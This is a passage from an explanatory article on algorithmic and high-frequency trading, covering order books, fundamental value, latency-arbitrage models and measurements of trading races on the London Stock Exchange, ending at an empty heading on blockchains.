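# Trading algorithms and economic fundamentals: competition among autonomous traders and flash crashes

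## Trading algorithms, market prices and fundamental value

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of shares, bonds, currencies and other financial assets by computer programs that set the price, size or timing of orders with little or no human involvement. These programs now do most of the trading in the largest share and futures markets, and the fastest react in millionths of a second. Critics have long complained that such trading has become disconnected from economic fundamentals, meaning the profits, interest payments and business prospects that make an asset worth owning. This claim, called "decoupling" here, is a hypothesis, and testing it requires some understanding of how an exchange turns orders into prices.

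### How an order book makes a price

Most exchanges run on an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell, ranked by price and then usually by time of arrival. Traders who can wait post offers that name a price. Traders in a hurry send a market order, which names only a quantity and takes the best prices on the list until it is full. Suppose the book for a small company looks like this:

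| Offer | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.12 | 500 |
| Sell | $10.05 | 300 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 200 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 300 |
| Buy | $9.97 | 300 |
| Buy | $9.90 | 400 |

The gap between the best buying price and the best selling price, here two cents, is the spread. Now a pension fund that needs cash sends a market order to sell 1,000 shares. The exchange matches 300 of them at $10.00, 300 at $9.97 and the last 400 at $9.90. The fund receives $9,951, and its order leaves the latest price 1% lower and the buying side of the book empty. If the next buyer bids only $9.50, the next seller to send a market order gets that price, even though nobody has learned anything new about the company.

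If each buying offer had been ten times as large, the whole order would have gone through at $10.00 and the price would not have moved. A market's liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far. It can vanish quickly because traders can usually cancel the offers they have posted.

In many markets, market makers post many of the waiting offers. They quote a buying and a selling price at the same time and earn the difference, called the spread. A market maker who buys 100 shares at $10.00 and soon sells them at $10.02 earns $2 without holding any view of the company. Market makers can lose money when news changes a share's value before they update their quotes. If an announcement makes the share worth $9.80, the first trader to react sells to the market maker at $10.00, and the loss of 20 cents a share cancels the gain from ten ordinary round trips. Market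 makers therefore spend heavily on changing their quotes quickly. In bad moments they withdraw their quotes altogether, just when sellers need them most.

### Fundamental value and the traders who enforce it

An asset's fundamental value is what it is worth given the income that investors expect from it, as distinct from its current price. The standard calculation adds up the expected payments and discounts each one for the wait:

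$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{E[D_t]}{(1+r)^t}$$

where $E[D_t]$ is the payment expected in year $t$ and $r$ is the yearly return that investors require. If the company in the example will pay 50 cents a share every year for ever, and investors require 5%, the sum comes to 0.50/0.05, or $10. Cut the expected payment to 45 cents and the value drops to $9. Leave the payment alone but let the required return fall to 4%, and the value rises to $12.50 with no news about the company at all. Both inputs are estimates, so nobody can look the true figure up. Researchers who want to know whether a price has strayed from it have to work indirectly, for instance by checking whether price moves coincide with news and whether they later reverse.

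Self-interest is meant to keep price and value together. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described the mechanism in his speech *Monsters in the deep* (Hall, 2024). He calls a price "fair" when it reflects all available information, and uses "value trader" for anyone who looks for information about fundamentals that the price doesn't reflect. After the pension fund's sale, a value trader who has calculated that the share is worth $10 sees it on offer near $9.90 and buys until the discount is gone. A value trader who learns early that the yearly payment will fall to 45 cents sells to every buyer offering more than $9. The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that enough of this activity produces fair prices, even though no participant is aiming for them.

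The two sales may look identical in the trading record, with 1,000 shares sold and the price down to $9.90. They can be told apart only later, when one price recovers and the other does not. Much of the difficulty in judging fast markets comes from this delay.

Hall considers markets only roughly efficient. Some information is always missing or underweighted, and many participants trade because of constraints, as the pension fund did, with no opinion about value. What he calls the flow-analysis trader studies supply and demand and can exploit these constraints. If a share is already cheap but more forced selling is coming, this trader sells too, and pushes the price further from its fair level. Hall admits that real traders mix the two styles.

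### Three kinds of trading software

Most trading programs are high-speed algorithms whose rules programmers write by hand in advance. A program might quote prices one cent either side of the midpoint, cancel all its orders if the index future drops by two ticks, and stop trading after a fixed loss. High-frequency trading (HFT) is the extreme form, with very high speed, a large number of orders and short holding periods.

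In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein, an economist at the Wharton School, distinguishes older trading programs, which follow their owners' instructions, from algorithms that learn by trial and error, which find strategies their owners would not have thought of. These algorithms use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and increasingly chooses those that earned more. In the simple version Goldstein uses in his research, the program keeps a table estimating the payoff of each possible action in each market situation. After every trade, it blends the result into the matching estimate. One setting determines how much the new result counts against past experience, and another determines how often the program tries something other than its current best choice.

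LLM trading agents are newer. They use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to make trading decisions. The model receives news stories, recent prices and an account balance as text and writes back a decision, which ordinary code converts into an order. It typically takes seconds to answer, so it is too slow for trading that depends on reacting within microseconds.

The line between hand-written and learning software is less clear than these descriptions suggest. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 cites a finding by the Dutch markets regulator that trading firms on the Euronext exchange use machine learning, explicitly or implicitly, in 80 to 100% of their trading algorithms. That figure can include programs that only produce a forecast and leave hand-written rules or a person to act on it. Hall understood current practice to be using deep learning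 to find signals and more traditional algorithms to trade on them. The IMF judged from the evidence that firms had not yet widely built autonomous AI trading agents, and everyone it consulted expected to keep a "human in the loop" for another three to five years, especially for large decisions.

Almost all exchange records, price statistics and crash investigations concern hand-written algorithms. Goldstein notes that no available data show which market participants use which algorithms, so he and his colleagues study learning algorithms in simulated markets. Market records so far also contain little evidence about LLM agents. Applying a result about one kind of software to another requires an argument that it still holds.

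### How much of the trading is automated

Algorithmic trading is a much broader category than high-frequency trading (HFT). In a December 2020 consultation paper, ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explained that EU law treats trading as algorithmic if a computer decides such things as whether to place an order, when, at what price and in what size, with limited or no human intervention. To count as HFT, the trading must also use equipment that minimizes delay, involve no human in individual orders, and have a high message rate, which the rules set at an average of at least two messages per second in one instrument or four across a trading venue.

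The wider measure includes much trading that doesn't rely on speed or ignore fundamental value. If a fund manager spends months studying a company, decides to buy a million shares, and hands the order to a program that splits it into small pieces over a day, every piece counts as algorithmic trading.

The IMF put algorithmic trading at about 70% of US share trading in 2024. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) cites a textbook figure of 92% for 2019, so even this basic number depends on the source. Estimates for high-frequency trading (HFT) are older and even less precise. The same paper gives a range of 26 to 61% of US share volume between 2006 and 2018, with the peak around the financial crisis. Using data from 52 trading venues, ESMA found that about 60% of EU share trading was high-frequency in 2018 and 2019. The Australian regulator, ASIC, reported a much lower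 figure. Its *High-frequency trading in Australian equities and the Australian–US dollar cross rate* (2018) shows HFT falling from 27% of share trading in the third quarter of 2015 to 25% three years later.

Some of this spread comes from definitions. An earlier ESMA study, summarized in *Esma Struggles to Define HFT* (Flanagan, 2014), covered 100 stocks in nine countries in May 2013 and put HFT at 24% to 43% of the value traded, depending on the method. The lower figure counts firms that identify themselves as high-frequency traders. The higher figure classifies trading stock by stock and also includes fast trading by investment banks. The same two methods give 58% and 76% of orders, and WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* used the higher figure for its headline. Fast traders post and cancel far more orders than they trade, so they look larger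 when measured by orders.

The IMF's figure for US futures is "more than half". A study by the US futures regulator, which Gizmodo reported, looked at eight groups of contracts on the CME exchanges and found that at least 70% of trades were automated in every group except livestock.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) surveys the currency market every three years. BIS's *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025) reports that 59% of trading in April 2025 was electronic, almost unchanged from the previous survey. Electronic trading includes a person clicking on a quote, so 59% is closer to an upper limit on the share of algorithmic trading than an estimate of it. High-frequency trading accounts for about a quarter of transactions between the Australian and US dollars, according to LeapRate's report on a review by the Australian regulator.

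In the market for US government bonds (Treasuries), the usual proxy for HFT is principal trading firms, which trade their own money, largely through automated strategies. The Federal Reserve's *Principal Trading Firm Activity in Treasury Cash Markets* (2020) found that between April and December 2019 these firms did 61% of the trading on electronic interdealer platforms, but 21% of all Treasury trading. The same firm was on both sides of 5.4% of the volume on those platforms, usually because two of its algorithms had accidentally traded with each other. Trading volume therefore appears to be a poor measure of how many opinions about value are behind the trades.

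More recent figures cover only electronic trading. The DESK's *US Treasury e-trading declined in 2025* reports that electronic trading's share of volume fell four percentage points that year, to 55%, because traders handled more complicated package trades by voice. Coalition Greenwich's *The evolution of the U.S. Treasury CLOB* reports that order books like the one in the example handled $195 billion a day in the first half of 2025, roughly a fifth of a market that averaged about $1 trillion a day over the year. Machines therefore do most of the trading in American futures and in American and European shares, but nobody has shown that they do in the currency or Treasury markets as a whole.

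### Three senses of decoupling

The complaint about fundamentals runs together three claims, any of which can be true while the other two are false.

Profit decoupling means that a trader can profit without knowing what the asset is worth. It is older than computers. A market maker on a trading floor in the 1980s made money this way by buying at $10.00 and selling at $10.02 all day, while the price stayed in line with fundamental value and trading went no faster than people could speak. Today's principal trading firms resemble that market maker. *All-to-All Trading in the U.S. Treasury Market* (Chaboud, Correia Golay et al., 2025) describes them as basing their decisions mainly on immediate or near-term profitability and ending the day with small net positions.

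Price decoupling means that prices move, or stay wrong, without any matching change in fundamental value. It can happen without algorithms. For example, a fund whose clients are leaving may have to sell a share worth $10 week after week, until the price falls to $9. People have plenty of time to notice and act, and an investor who works out that the share is worth $10 can profit by buying it and waiting.

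Control decoupling means that events begin and end before a person could notice and act. Hall recalls that, as a trader, he would prepare several possible trades before the monthly US employment figures came out, then rush to execute the one that fitted the number. He says no sensible person now expects to make money systematically that way, because software trades first. But in this case the price moves because value has changed, and the winning program profits by incorporating a fact about the economy into the price.

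Evidence for one claim therefore does not establish another. Large profits at a firm that never estimates what assets are worth do not show that prices are wrong, and a price that falls in half a second may be falling to the right level. The crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within one afternoon, is the event people most often cite for all three claims, which is a reason to examine it separately for each. Testing for profit decoupling means finding out where fast traders' gains come from, testing for price decoupling means checking whether prices still respond to news and earnings, and testing for control decoupling means checking how long the events last and whether any person or safeguard interrupted them.

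## Theory: how a fast trader profits without valuing the asset

A market maker whose quote has gone out of date loses money to whoever trades on it first. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) modeled the resulting race in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, and much later theory about fast trading starts from their model. They call winning such a race sniping, which is also known as latency arbitrage.

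The model has one share, one exchange with an order book, and two groups of traders. Investors arrive at random, and each needs to buy or sell one share immediately for reasons of their own. Trading firms have no such need and only want to buy the share for less than it is worth and sell it for more. Everyone sees the same public signal, which in the model equals the share's fundamental value. The signal is usually constant but occasionally jumps.

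### One jump, eight messages

Suppose the share is worth $10.00 and eight firms have paid for the fastest equipment available. One acts as market maker, offering to buy one share just below $10.00 and to sell one just above it, while the other seven wait. Then the signal jumps to $10.04, which leaves the market maker's selling price more than three cents too low. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer to sell, and at the same instant the other seven send orders to buy at the old price.

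All eight messages reach the exchange together, because the firms saw the signal at the same time and have the same equipment. The exchange handles messages one at a time, and in the model chance decides which goes first. The cancellation goes first one time in eight. Otherwise, a firm pays about $10.01 for a share that all the firms know is worth $10.04.

Older theories explained the spread by private information, in which a market maker charges every customer a little because some of them know more. In this model nobody knows more, but the market maker still loses money when faster traders hit its outdated quotes before it can cancel them. If cancellations always arrived first, competition between the firms would push the spread to zero, since quoting has no other cost in the model. Budish and colleagues therefore blame the design of the exchange and propose replacing continuous trading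 with frequent auctions, for example one every tenth of a second.

### How wide the spread has to be

Let $h$ be half the spread, so that the market maker sells at $h$ above the share's value and buys at $h$ below it. Each hour investors make $\lambda_{invest}$ trades and the value jumps $\lambda_{jump}$ times. After a jump of size $J$, a successful sniper gains $J-h$, because the old quote already stood $h$ away from the old value. Jumps smaller than $h$ aren't worth sniping. The total prize from sniping is therefore, per hour,

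$$G=\lambda_{jump}\times E[\max(J-h,\,0)]$$

With $N$ fast firms, the market maker earns $h$ on every investor trade and loses every race except the one in $N$ that its own cancellation wins. Each sniper wins one race in $N$:

$$\text{market maker: } \lambda_{invest}\,h-\frac{N-1}{N}\,G \qquad\qquad \text{each sniper: } \frac{1}{N}\,G$$

Any firm can take either role, so market making and sniping must earn the same income. If market making paid better, a sniper would post a slightly better price and take over the business, and if sniping paid better, the market maker would stop quoting and become a sniper. Equal incomes imply that $\lambda_{invest}\,h=G$. This condition does not depend on the number of firms, because extra snipers beat the market maker more often but each sniper gets a smaller share of the prize, and the two effects cancel.

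The number of firms depends on the cost of speed. New firms enter until a sniper's income, $G/N$, only just covers $c$, the hourly cost of staying fast. Putting the conditions together gives

$$\lambda_{invest}\,h \;=\; \lambda_{jump}\,E[\max(J-h,\,0)] \;=\; N\,c$$

The first term is the amount investors pay, the middle term is the value of sniping, and the last term is the industry's total spending on speed.

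With 100 investor trades and 20 four-cent jumps an hour, the first equality becomes $100h=20(4-h)$, so $h$ is 0.67 cents and investors pay 66.7 cents an hour. If speed costs each firm 8.33 cents an hour, there is room for exactly eight firms. The market maker collects the 66.7 cents, loses 58.3 of it in the 17.5 races an hour that it fails to win, and keeps 8.33. Each of the seven snipers also makes 8.33 cents, which comes from the market maker and ultimately from the investors. All eight firms spend these earnings on equipment, so their profit after costs is zero.

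### An arms race that no firm can leave

Suppose every firm becomes ten times faster, so that messages that took ten milliseconds (thousandths of a second) now take one. The equations don't change, because none of them contains a delay. There are still 100 investor trades and 20 jumps, the half-spread is still 0.67 cents, and the market maker still wins one race in eight. Only the cost of equipment might change. If it doubles, the market can support four firms instead of eight, and investors still pay 66.7 cents an hour.

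All eight firms would gain from a truce in which they went back to slow equipment that cost nothing, because each would still make 8.33 cents an hour and could keep it. But a firm that broke the truce would win every race and take the whole 66.7 cents. After paying 8.33 cents for its equipment, it would clear 58.3 cents, seven times what it made by cooperating. Every firm has this same incentive, so the truce fails. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off than if they had cooperated.

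Real firms have paid a great deal for small gains in speed. In 2010 Spread Networks laid a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and saved roughly three milliseconds. Exchanges also sell speed, by charging for fast data feeds and for space beside their own computers. Budish, Lee and Shim (2019) argue in *Will the Market Fix the Market?* that exchanges make their money from these sales because competition keeps their trading fees low. An exchange that ended the race for speed would lose that income, which may be why few have tried.

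### Two prices for one index

In the 2015 paper, Budish and colleagues used the exchanges' own data feeds from 2005 to 2011 to compare the prices of two assets that track the same 500 American companies. One is an S&P 500 index future, which trades in Chicago. The other is SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the index and trades in New York. Over an hour, the two prices moved together almost perfectly. But in 2011 the correlation between their movements was only about 0.1 over ten milliseconds and less than 0.01 over one millisecond.

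Part of this is physical, since light needs about four milliseconds to cover the distance and traders in New York can't know what has happened in Chicago any sooner. While one price has moved and the other hasn't, a fast trader can buy the cheaper instrument and sell the more expensive one. In 2005 a typical opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds, and by 2011 it lasted 7. As the model predicts, competition among firms shortened the opportunities but hardly changed the profit on each one. Budish and colleagues estimated that the opportunities in this one pair were worth about $75 million a year.

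The gap between the two instruments closes within a fraction of a second, and both prices could be good estimates of what American companies are worth, so none of this is evidence that prices have decoupled from fundamentals.

### What the winner has to know

The winner also doesn't need to know whether the prices are good estimates of value. Suppose that the future and the fund both trade 10% above anything that company profits could justify. The future drops, and a sniper sells the fund at its old price before the market maker can cancel its bid. The sniper's gain depends on the size of the drop and on the spread, so it would be the same if the index were fairly priced or 10% too cheap. The program needs only a rule that one price follows the other and the speed to act on it first.

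Profit decoupling is therefore real for a single firm, but fast traders as a group still depend on slower people who want to trade a company's shares and on events that change the company's value. In the worked example, the half-spread is 80 cents divided by the number of investor trades per hour plus 20. With 20 investor trades an hour instead of 100, it widens to 2 cents, and the fast firms' total income falls to 40 cents. With no investors, it reaches 4 cents, as wide as the jumps themselves, so sniping earns nothing and there is no income to support even one fast firm. Fast firms also earn nothing if the jumps stop, because quotes don't go stale when a share's value never changes.

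### Who pays for the signal

In the model, the signal arrives at no cost. In a real market, the Chicago future usually moves because somebody has traded it, and some of those traders have paid for research on the economy. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) pointed out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that if prices already reflected everything worth knowing, this research would earn nothing, because each trader could stop paying for it and get the same information from the price. But if they all stopped, the price would contain no information, and research would become profitable again. The market therefore has no stable state in which research is costly and prices are perfectly informative.

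Grossman and Stiglitz escaped the contradiction by making the price a blurred signal. In their model a trader can pay to learn part of what an asset will return. The others see only the price, and they can't tell whether it is high because researchers have found good news or because the supply of the asset happens to be low. That uncertainty lets researchers earn enough to cover their costs, and traders take up research until it pays no better than going without. The result is what the paper calls an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". As long as some traders do research and others don't, the model gives an exact measure of how informative the price is:

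$$\rho^2 = 1-\frac{e^{2ac}-1}{n}$$

Here $\rho^2$ is the squared correlation between the price and what the researchers know, so a value of 1 means the price reveals all of it. The cost of research is $c$, traders' dislike of risk is $a$, and $n$ is the ratio of the asset's variation that research can uncover to the variation that it can't. If the two parts are equal and $ac$ is 0.05, $\rho^2$ is 0.89. Doubling the cost of research lowers it to 0.78. Surprisingly, the amount of random trading doesn't appear in the formula. More random trading makes the price harder to read, but it also makes research more profitable, and enough new researchers arrive to return $\rho^2$ to its previous value.

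Researchers also need someone to trade with. Dow and Gorton, in an encyclopedia entry, describe "noise traders" as people who trade for reasons other than information, such as a pension fund that sells because it needs cash. Economists added noise traders to their models because a well-informed trader usually can't make money without them. Anyone else would refuse the trade, suspecting that the informed trader knew something they didn't. Researchers and snipers therefore rely on the same customers.

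They can also conflict directly. Suppose an analyst finds that a share is worth 4 cents more than its price and starts to buy. A fast program that detects the pattern buys the remaining cheap shares first, and the analyst pays more for the rest. Stiglitz (2014) argued in *Tapping the Brakes* that algorithms which extract information from other people's trades can take their profits from those who studied the real economy. Research then earns less, people do less of it, and prices become less informative. In the 1980 formula, losing part of the reward to a faster trader has much the same effect as a rise in $c$.

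*High-Frequency Trading and Market Performance* adds this conflict to the sniping model. Its snipers infer what better-informed investors know from the flow of orders, rather than from a public signal, and then trade against the market maker's quotes alongside them. Faster snipers leave an informed investor less time to trade before others learn the information, so research becomes less worthwhile. The spread narrows, however, because the market maker faces fewer customers who know more. In the original model, ten times more speed changed nothing because the signal was free, but here someone has to produce the information. Theory alone can't settle whether the benefit to people who want to trade cheaply or the harm to people who do research is larger in practice.

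### Traders as an ecology

The physicist Doyne Farmer and the economist Spyros Skouras offered a more general way to describe who lives off whom. Farmer and Skouras (2011), in *An ecological perspective on the future of computer trading*, a review for the British government, treat trading strategies as species and market inefficiencies as their food. They measure each relationship by what happens to the returns of one activity, $r_A$, when the amount of money in another, $x_B$, grows:

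$$g_{AB}=\frac{\partial r_A}{\partial x_B}$$

Two strategies compete if each lowers the other's returns, and they are symbiotic if each raises the other's returns. If a strategy gains when another grows but lowers that other strategy's returns, it is the predator and the other is its prey. Snipers compete with one another and prey on market makers. Investors and market makers are closer to symbiotic. In the worked example, increasing investor trades from 100 to 1,000 an hour cuts the half-spread from 0.67 to 0.08 cents and raises the fast firms' total income from 66.7 to 78.4 cents.

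Farmer and Skouras give the example of mutual funds that keep a fixed share of their money in each stock. Such a fund sells some of a stock when its price rises and buys more when it falls, which tends to reverse the price move. Programs called pairs traders track stocks that normally move together, and trade ahead of the funds by buying whichever has fallen and selling whichever has risen. They don't need to value either company. Their trades help correct prices that separated by accident, but if the prices separated because of real news about one of the companies, the trades push its price the wrong way.

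Such opportunities fade slowly as traders put more money into exploiting them. At Prediction Company, a trading firm where Farmer had been chief scientist, the correlation between one such program's forecasts and price movements over the next two weeks fell from about 15% in 1975 to 5% in 1998. Farmer and Skouras explain the slow decline with a rough calculation. A strategy's Sharpe ratio, $S$, is its average yearly return divided by the variability of that return. Investors need about $4/S^2$ years of data to be confident that the strategy works, and as long again to test it with real money. The two stages together take about eight years for a good ordinary strategy with a ratio of 1, and about a month for a fast market maker with a ratio of 10, which is close to a figure they cite from trading records.

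By that reasoning, sniping should have disappeared long ago, but in the model it survives because the exchange's rules recreate the opportunity at every jump, and more competition only changes who gets it. Farmer and Skouras also regard competition over speed as a wasteful arms race in which the participants together lose more than they win. They cite an estimate of $1.8 billion a year for the cost of fast access to exchanges, though they weren't sure which markets it covered.

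According to Farmer and Skouras, the most popular programs for carrying out large orders take little account of what the right price is. Some aim for the average price of the day and others for a fixed share of trading volume, and both kinds depend on other traders to stop prices from drifting far from fundamentals. Farmer and Skouras see little reason to expect good prices in a market that such programs dominate, but they don't say how many value traders would be enough. Answering that would require records of who trades with whom and at whose expense, which regulators in most countries did not collect at the time. In a talk twelve years later, *What have we learnt about financial ecology, market speed & auctions?* (London School of Economics, 2023), Skouras judged that the work of identifying the species and their interactions was still at an early stage.

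### What the sniping model assumes away

The model's biggest simplification is that the signal equals fundamental value. Apart from the spread and the brief delay in posting a new quote, the model's price always matches that value, so the model can't be used to argue that fast trading pulls prices away from fundamentals. In real markets, the signal is usually another price, which can be wrong. If a clumsy sale pushes down the Chicago future when fundamentals haven't changed, the same snipers will push down the price in New York within milliseconds.

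Firms in the model also never run out of money or grow too afraid to trade. When one market maker quits, another immediately replaces it at the same spread, whereas actual market makers withdraw when market conditions are bad. The model contains nothing like a crash, and explaining one requires other assumptions, such as many fast programs all buying or all selling together.

The model also simplifies investors, who trade one share at a time and pay whatever the spread is. A real fund might trade less when the spread widens, which would be a further harm from sniping, or it might post its own offers and wait. It may also split a large order into many small ones, and fast traders can look for the pattern these make.

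Finally, prices in the model can take any value, whereas real exchanges make traders quote in fixed steps, often of one cent. Many offers therefore queue at the same price, and a firm at the front trades more often with ordinary investors and is less likely to be left buying just before the price falls. In his 2023 talk, Skouras said that he and Farmer had estimated the value of a place in the queue and found it to be the main reason to be faster than others. He said researchers had neglected it in favour of sniping. If they are right, counting only the races that fast firms win will leave out much of their profit from speed.

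## Market records: how often trading algorithms race and who wins

Testing the sniping model against a real market requires a record of the firms that lost each race, which ordinary market data don't contain. An exchange's public feed lists every change to the order book (each new offer, cancellation and trade), but a message that arrives too late changes nothing, so it isn't listed.

But the exchange does send the loser a reply. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used those replies to make the first broad measurement of racing. Aquilina and O'Neill worked at the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, which used its legal powers to obtain all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between August and October 2015, and cover every share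 in the FTSE 350, an index of Britain's 350 largest listed companies. Each message has a timestamp accurate to a microsecond (a millionth of a second), recorded at the outer edge of the exchange's network, where the message leaves the trading firm's control.

### Finding races in error messages

Suppose a market maker is offering 500 shares at £10.00 when good news arrives. Firm A's buy order reaches the exchange first. Firm B's order arrives 7 microseconds later, and the market maker's cancellation 5 microseconds after that. The public feed shows only a trade of 500 shares at £10.00, which could have come from a pension fund. The full message record also includes the exchange's replies that Firm B's order expired unfilled and that the market maker's cancellation came too late.

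Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants acted at the same time on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book. At least one had to be trying to trade, at least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail.

The researchers counted two messages as arriving at "the same time" if the second sender could not have been responding to the first message. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest traders needed another 29 to react to the report. If the second message arrived sooner than that, its sender must have been reacting to something else, most likely whatever had prompted the first. The resulting time limit averaged about 200 microseconds, and the researchers capped it at 500. Coincidence can explain only a few of the races they found. If messages had arrived at random,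 the average share in the FTSE 100, which covers the 100 largest companies, would have had fewer than four such pairs a day even with the 500-microsecond limit.

A typical FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The average for the next 250 companies was 70. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. A typical FTSE 100 share's races lasted 0.043 seconds a day in total and accounted for about 22% of the day's trading volume. Margins were so small that in about 4% of races the firm whose message arrived second won, because that message took a slightly faster path through the exchange's computers.

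### Six firms and their counterparties

Three firms won about 55% of the races, and six won 82%. The same six firms accounted for 87% of the losses, as one would expect if several firms are almost equally fast and luck often decides between them.

The market maker in the original model is as fast as the snipers and wins its share of races by canceling its quotes. In London, cancellations won only about 10% of races, and most of the quotes snipers hit belonged to slower participants.

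| Participants in FTSE 100 races | Races won | Share of race volume as the sniper | Share of race volume as the owner of the quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fast firms that mainly snipe | 54% | 57% | 11% |
| Two fast firms that also quote heavily | 28% | 22% | 31% |
| Everyone else | 18% | 21% | 58% |

The slower participants tried to cancel in under 8% of the races that involved their quotes, compared with 35% for the top six. Aquilina and colleagues guess that by the time a slow firm realizes its quote is stale, it has already learned that somebody traded against it. Slow market makers can still survive in the model, because the spread that makes quoting as profitable as sniping for a fast firm is also just wide enough for a slow one to break even.

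Faster market makers had more chances to cancel a quote before a sniper hit it, but when they failed, they lost almost as much as slower ones. The top six firms lost an average of 1.7 basis points (hundredths of a percent) on those trades, and everyone else lost 1.9. Both groups made a small profit on quotes that other traders accepted outside races.

### Half a tick at a time

The average race was worth about half a tick, or around £2. A tick is the smallest step by which a price can move. The researchers calculated this value by comparing the price in the race with the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices ten seconds later. Some winners had misjudged the signal, and about a fifth of races showed a loss after one second.

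Because this benchmark is itself a market price, the London data can't show whether racing made prices less accurate. Sniping is just as profitable when shares are overpriced, so the study would have found much the same races and profits even if shares had been mispriced throughout. Message records also can't show whether analysts did less research because faster traders were capturing some of the profit from it.

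The records allow an estimate of what racing costs other traders. Race profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading volume, or 0.53 basis points of the volume traded outside races, which in the model is the source of those profits. On a £10,000 purchase, 0.53 basis points is 53 pence. The average trade in the sample cost a little over 3 basis points, measured as the distance between the price paid and the midpoint. Dividing 0.53 by this figure, Aquilina and colleagues conclude that a market without races would be about 17% cheaper to trade in. This estimate is calculated from the model and assumes that a change in exchange design, such as the frequent auctions Budish has proposed, would end the races and that competition would pass the whole saving on to investors.

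The result also depends heavily on what counts as simultaneous. With a limit of 50 microseconds, races make up 10% of trading volume and the saving is 7%. With a limit of 3 milliseconds, they make up 44% of volume and the saving is 42%. A longer limit includes races between firms with good but not outstanding equipment. It also makes it more likely that the second firm was responding to the first.

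### From London to $5 billion a year

Daily race profits in London rose and fell almost in proportion to trading volume, which explained 81% of their variation. The researchers estimated worldwide race profits at $4.8 billion a year by multiplying the 0.42 basis points by the value of shares traded on electronic order books in 2018, roughly $114 trillion. Their narrowest definition of a race gives $2.3 billion and their widest $8.4 billion. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy, the central estimate rises to between $6.5 billion and $7 billion.

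That range covers uncertainty about how to define a race, but not about whether London is typical. In the United States, shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so a price change on one can start races on many others, and the London rate may be too low for the US. The worldwide volume figures also include some opening and closing auctions, where nobody can snipe, which makes the estimate too high. They omit futures, bonds, currencies and options. The $5 billion is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate for shares alone.

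Aquilina and colleagues hoped that researchers and regulators elsewhere would repeat the analysis, but no full replication with message data from another market seems to have appeared. In 2021 most regulators did not collect the messages. The closest evidence comes from dark pools, trading venues that hide their orders and take their prices from public exchanges. The study behind Markets Media's *Sharks in the dark* found that fast firms almost never posted offers in dark pools, but often traded against other traders' offers when the price taken from the exchange was out of date. Venues that randomized the moment of execution countered this.

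*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) examined more than a year of public data on one heavily traded futures contract at CME, an American exchange. The exchange often processed consecutive transactions within a fraction of a microsecond, and the activity after trades looked like racing. But the public feed leaves out failed orders, so it can't confirm how many firms were competing or who lost.

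### The price of first place

An exchange's computer handles the messages for each share one at a time, so only one message can be first in line. This line is separate from the queue of standing offers at a single price, and Skouras considered that queue more valuable. To get to the front of the message line, firms pay for microwave links, undersea cables and specialized hardware, on top of what exchanges charge them for speed. Some have bought or rented property next to exchanges or on their roofs, and in 2021 the press reported plans for dedicated satellite links between continents.

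The $5 billion is an estimate of what firms win from races each year. It would also equal their yearly spending on speed if, as in the sniping model, new firms entered until the industry spent all its winnings that way. *Nanosecond Microstructure*, by Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp, describes the $5 billion as social waste, but with six firms winning four races in five, the leaders may well keep some of it. Aquilina and colleagues cite a study of Swedish data in which the faster high-frequency firms earned significantly more than the slower ones, although that study didn't separate sniping from the firms' other trading.

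Newer records show that the fastest firms have little room left to improve. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) gives reaction times for Eurex, its derivatives exchange, in February 2025. The equipment there imposes a minimum of 2,787 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) between market data leaving the exchange and a reply arriving. In the most active products, around ten firms replied within 43 nanoseconds of that minimum, about the time a signal takes to travel nine meters of cable. Deutsche Börse equalizes its customers' cables to within 35 centimeters because a longer cable would put a firm at a disadvantage. The figures don't show how the ten firms divide the wins, so it's unclear from them whether wins are more or less concentrated than they were in London in 2015.

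Equipment this fast can do very little calculation. Taibi and colleagues, who sorted traders in European index futures by reaction time, explain that the fastest group uses field-programmable gate arrays, chips that engineers wire for one specific task. Such a chip can check whether a price or an order size has passed a threshold, but it can't run a complex algorithm, let alone estimate the future profits of 50 companies. Slower software can adjust the thresholds and could in principle take account of fundamental value. During the race, though, the firm applies a rule about prices and quantities, which is good evidence of profit decoupling.

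Some firms start replying to market data before they have read it. The price and quantity in a packet can take up to 100 nanoseconds to arrive, and the exchange's network gives priority to whichever reply begins first. A firm can therefore start transmitting when the packet's first bit arrives and decide what to do with the message while reading the rest of the packet. Deutsche Börse calls this speculative triggering. The practice burdened the trading system with pointless messages, so since July 2020 Eurex has let firms divert unwanted replies mid-transmission to an address where network equipment discards them.

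The practice has led to a legal dispute. Mosaic, a French trading firm, claims that market participants lost €75 million because Eurex let Mosaic's rivals flood the exchange's systems with corrupted messages ahead of market data. Eurex denies the claim, according to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by "corrupted" messages as HFT dispute escalates*. Mosaic's lawsuit failed on procedural grounds, and the firm is now taking its complaint to ESMA.

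### Failed attempts on public blockchains

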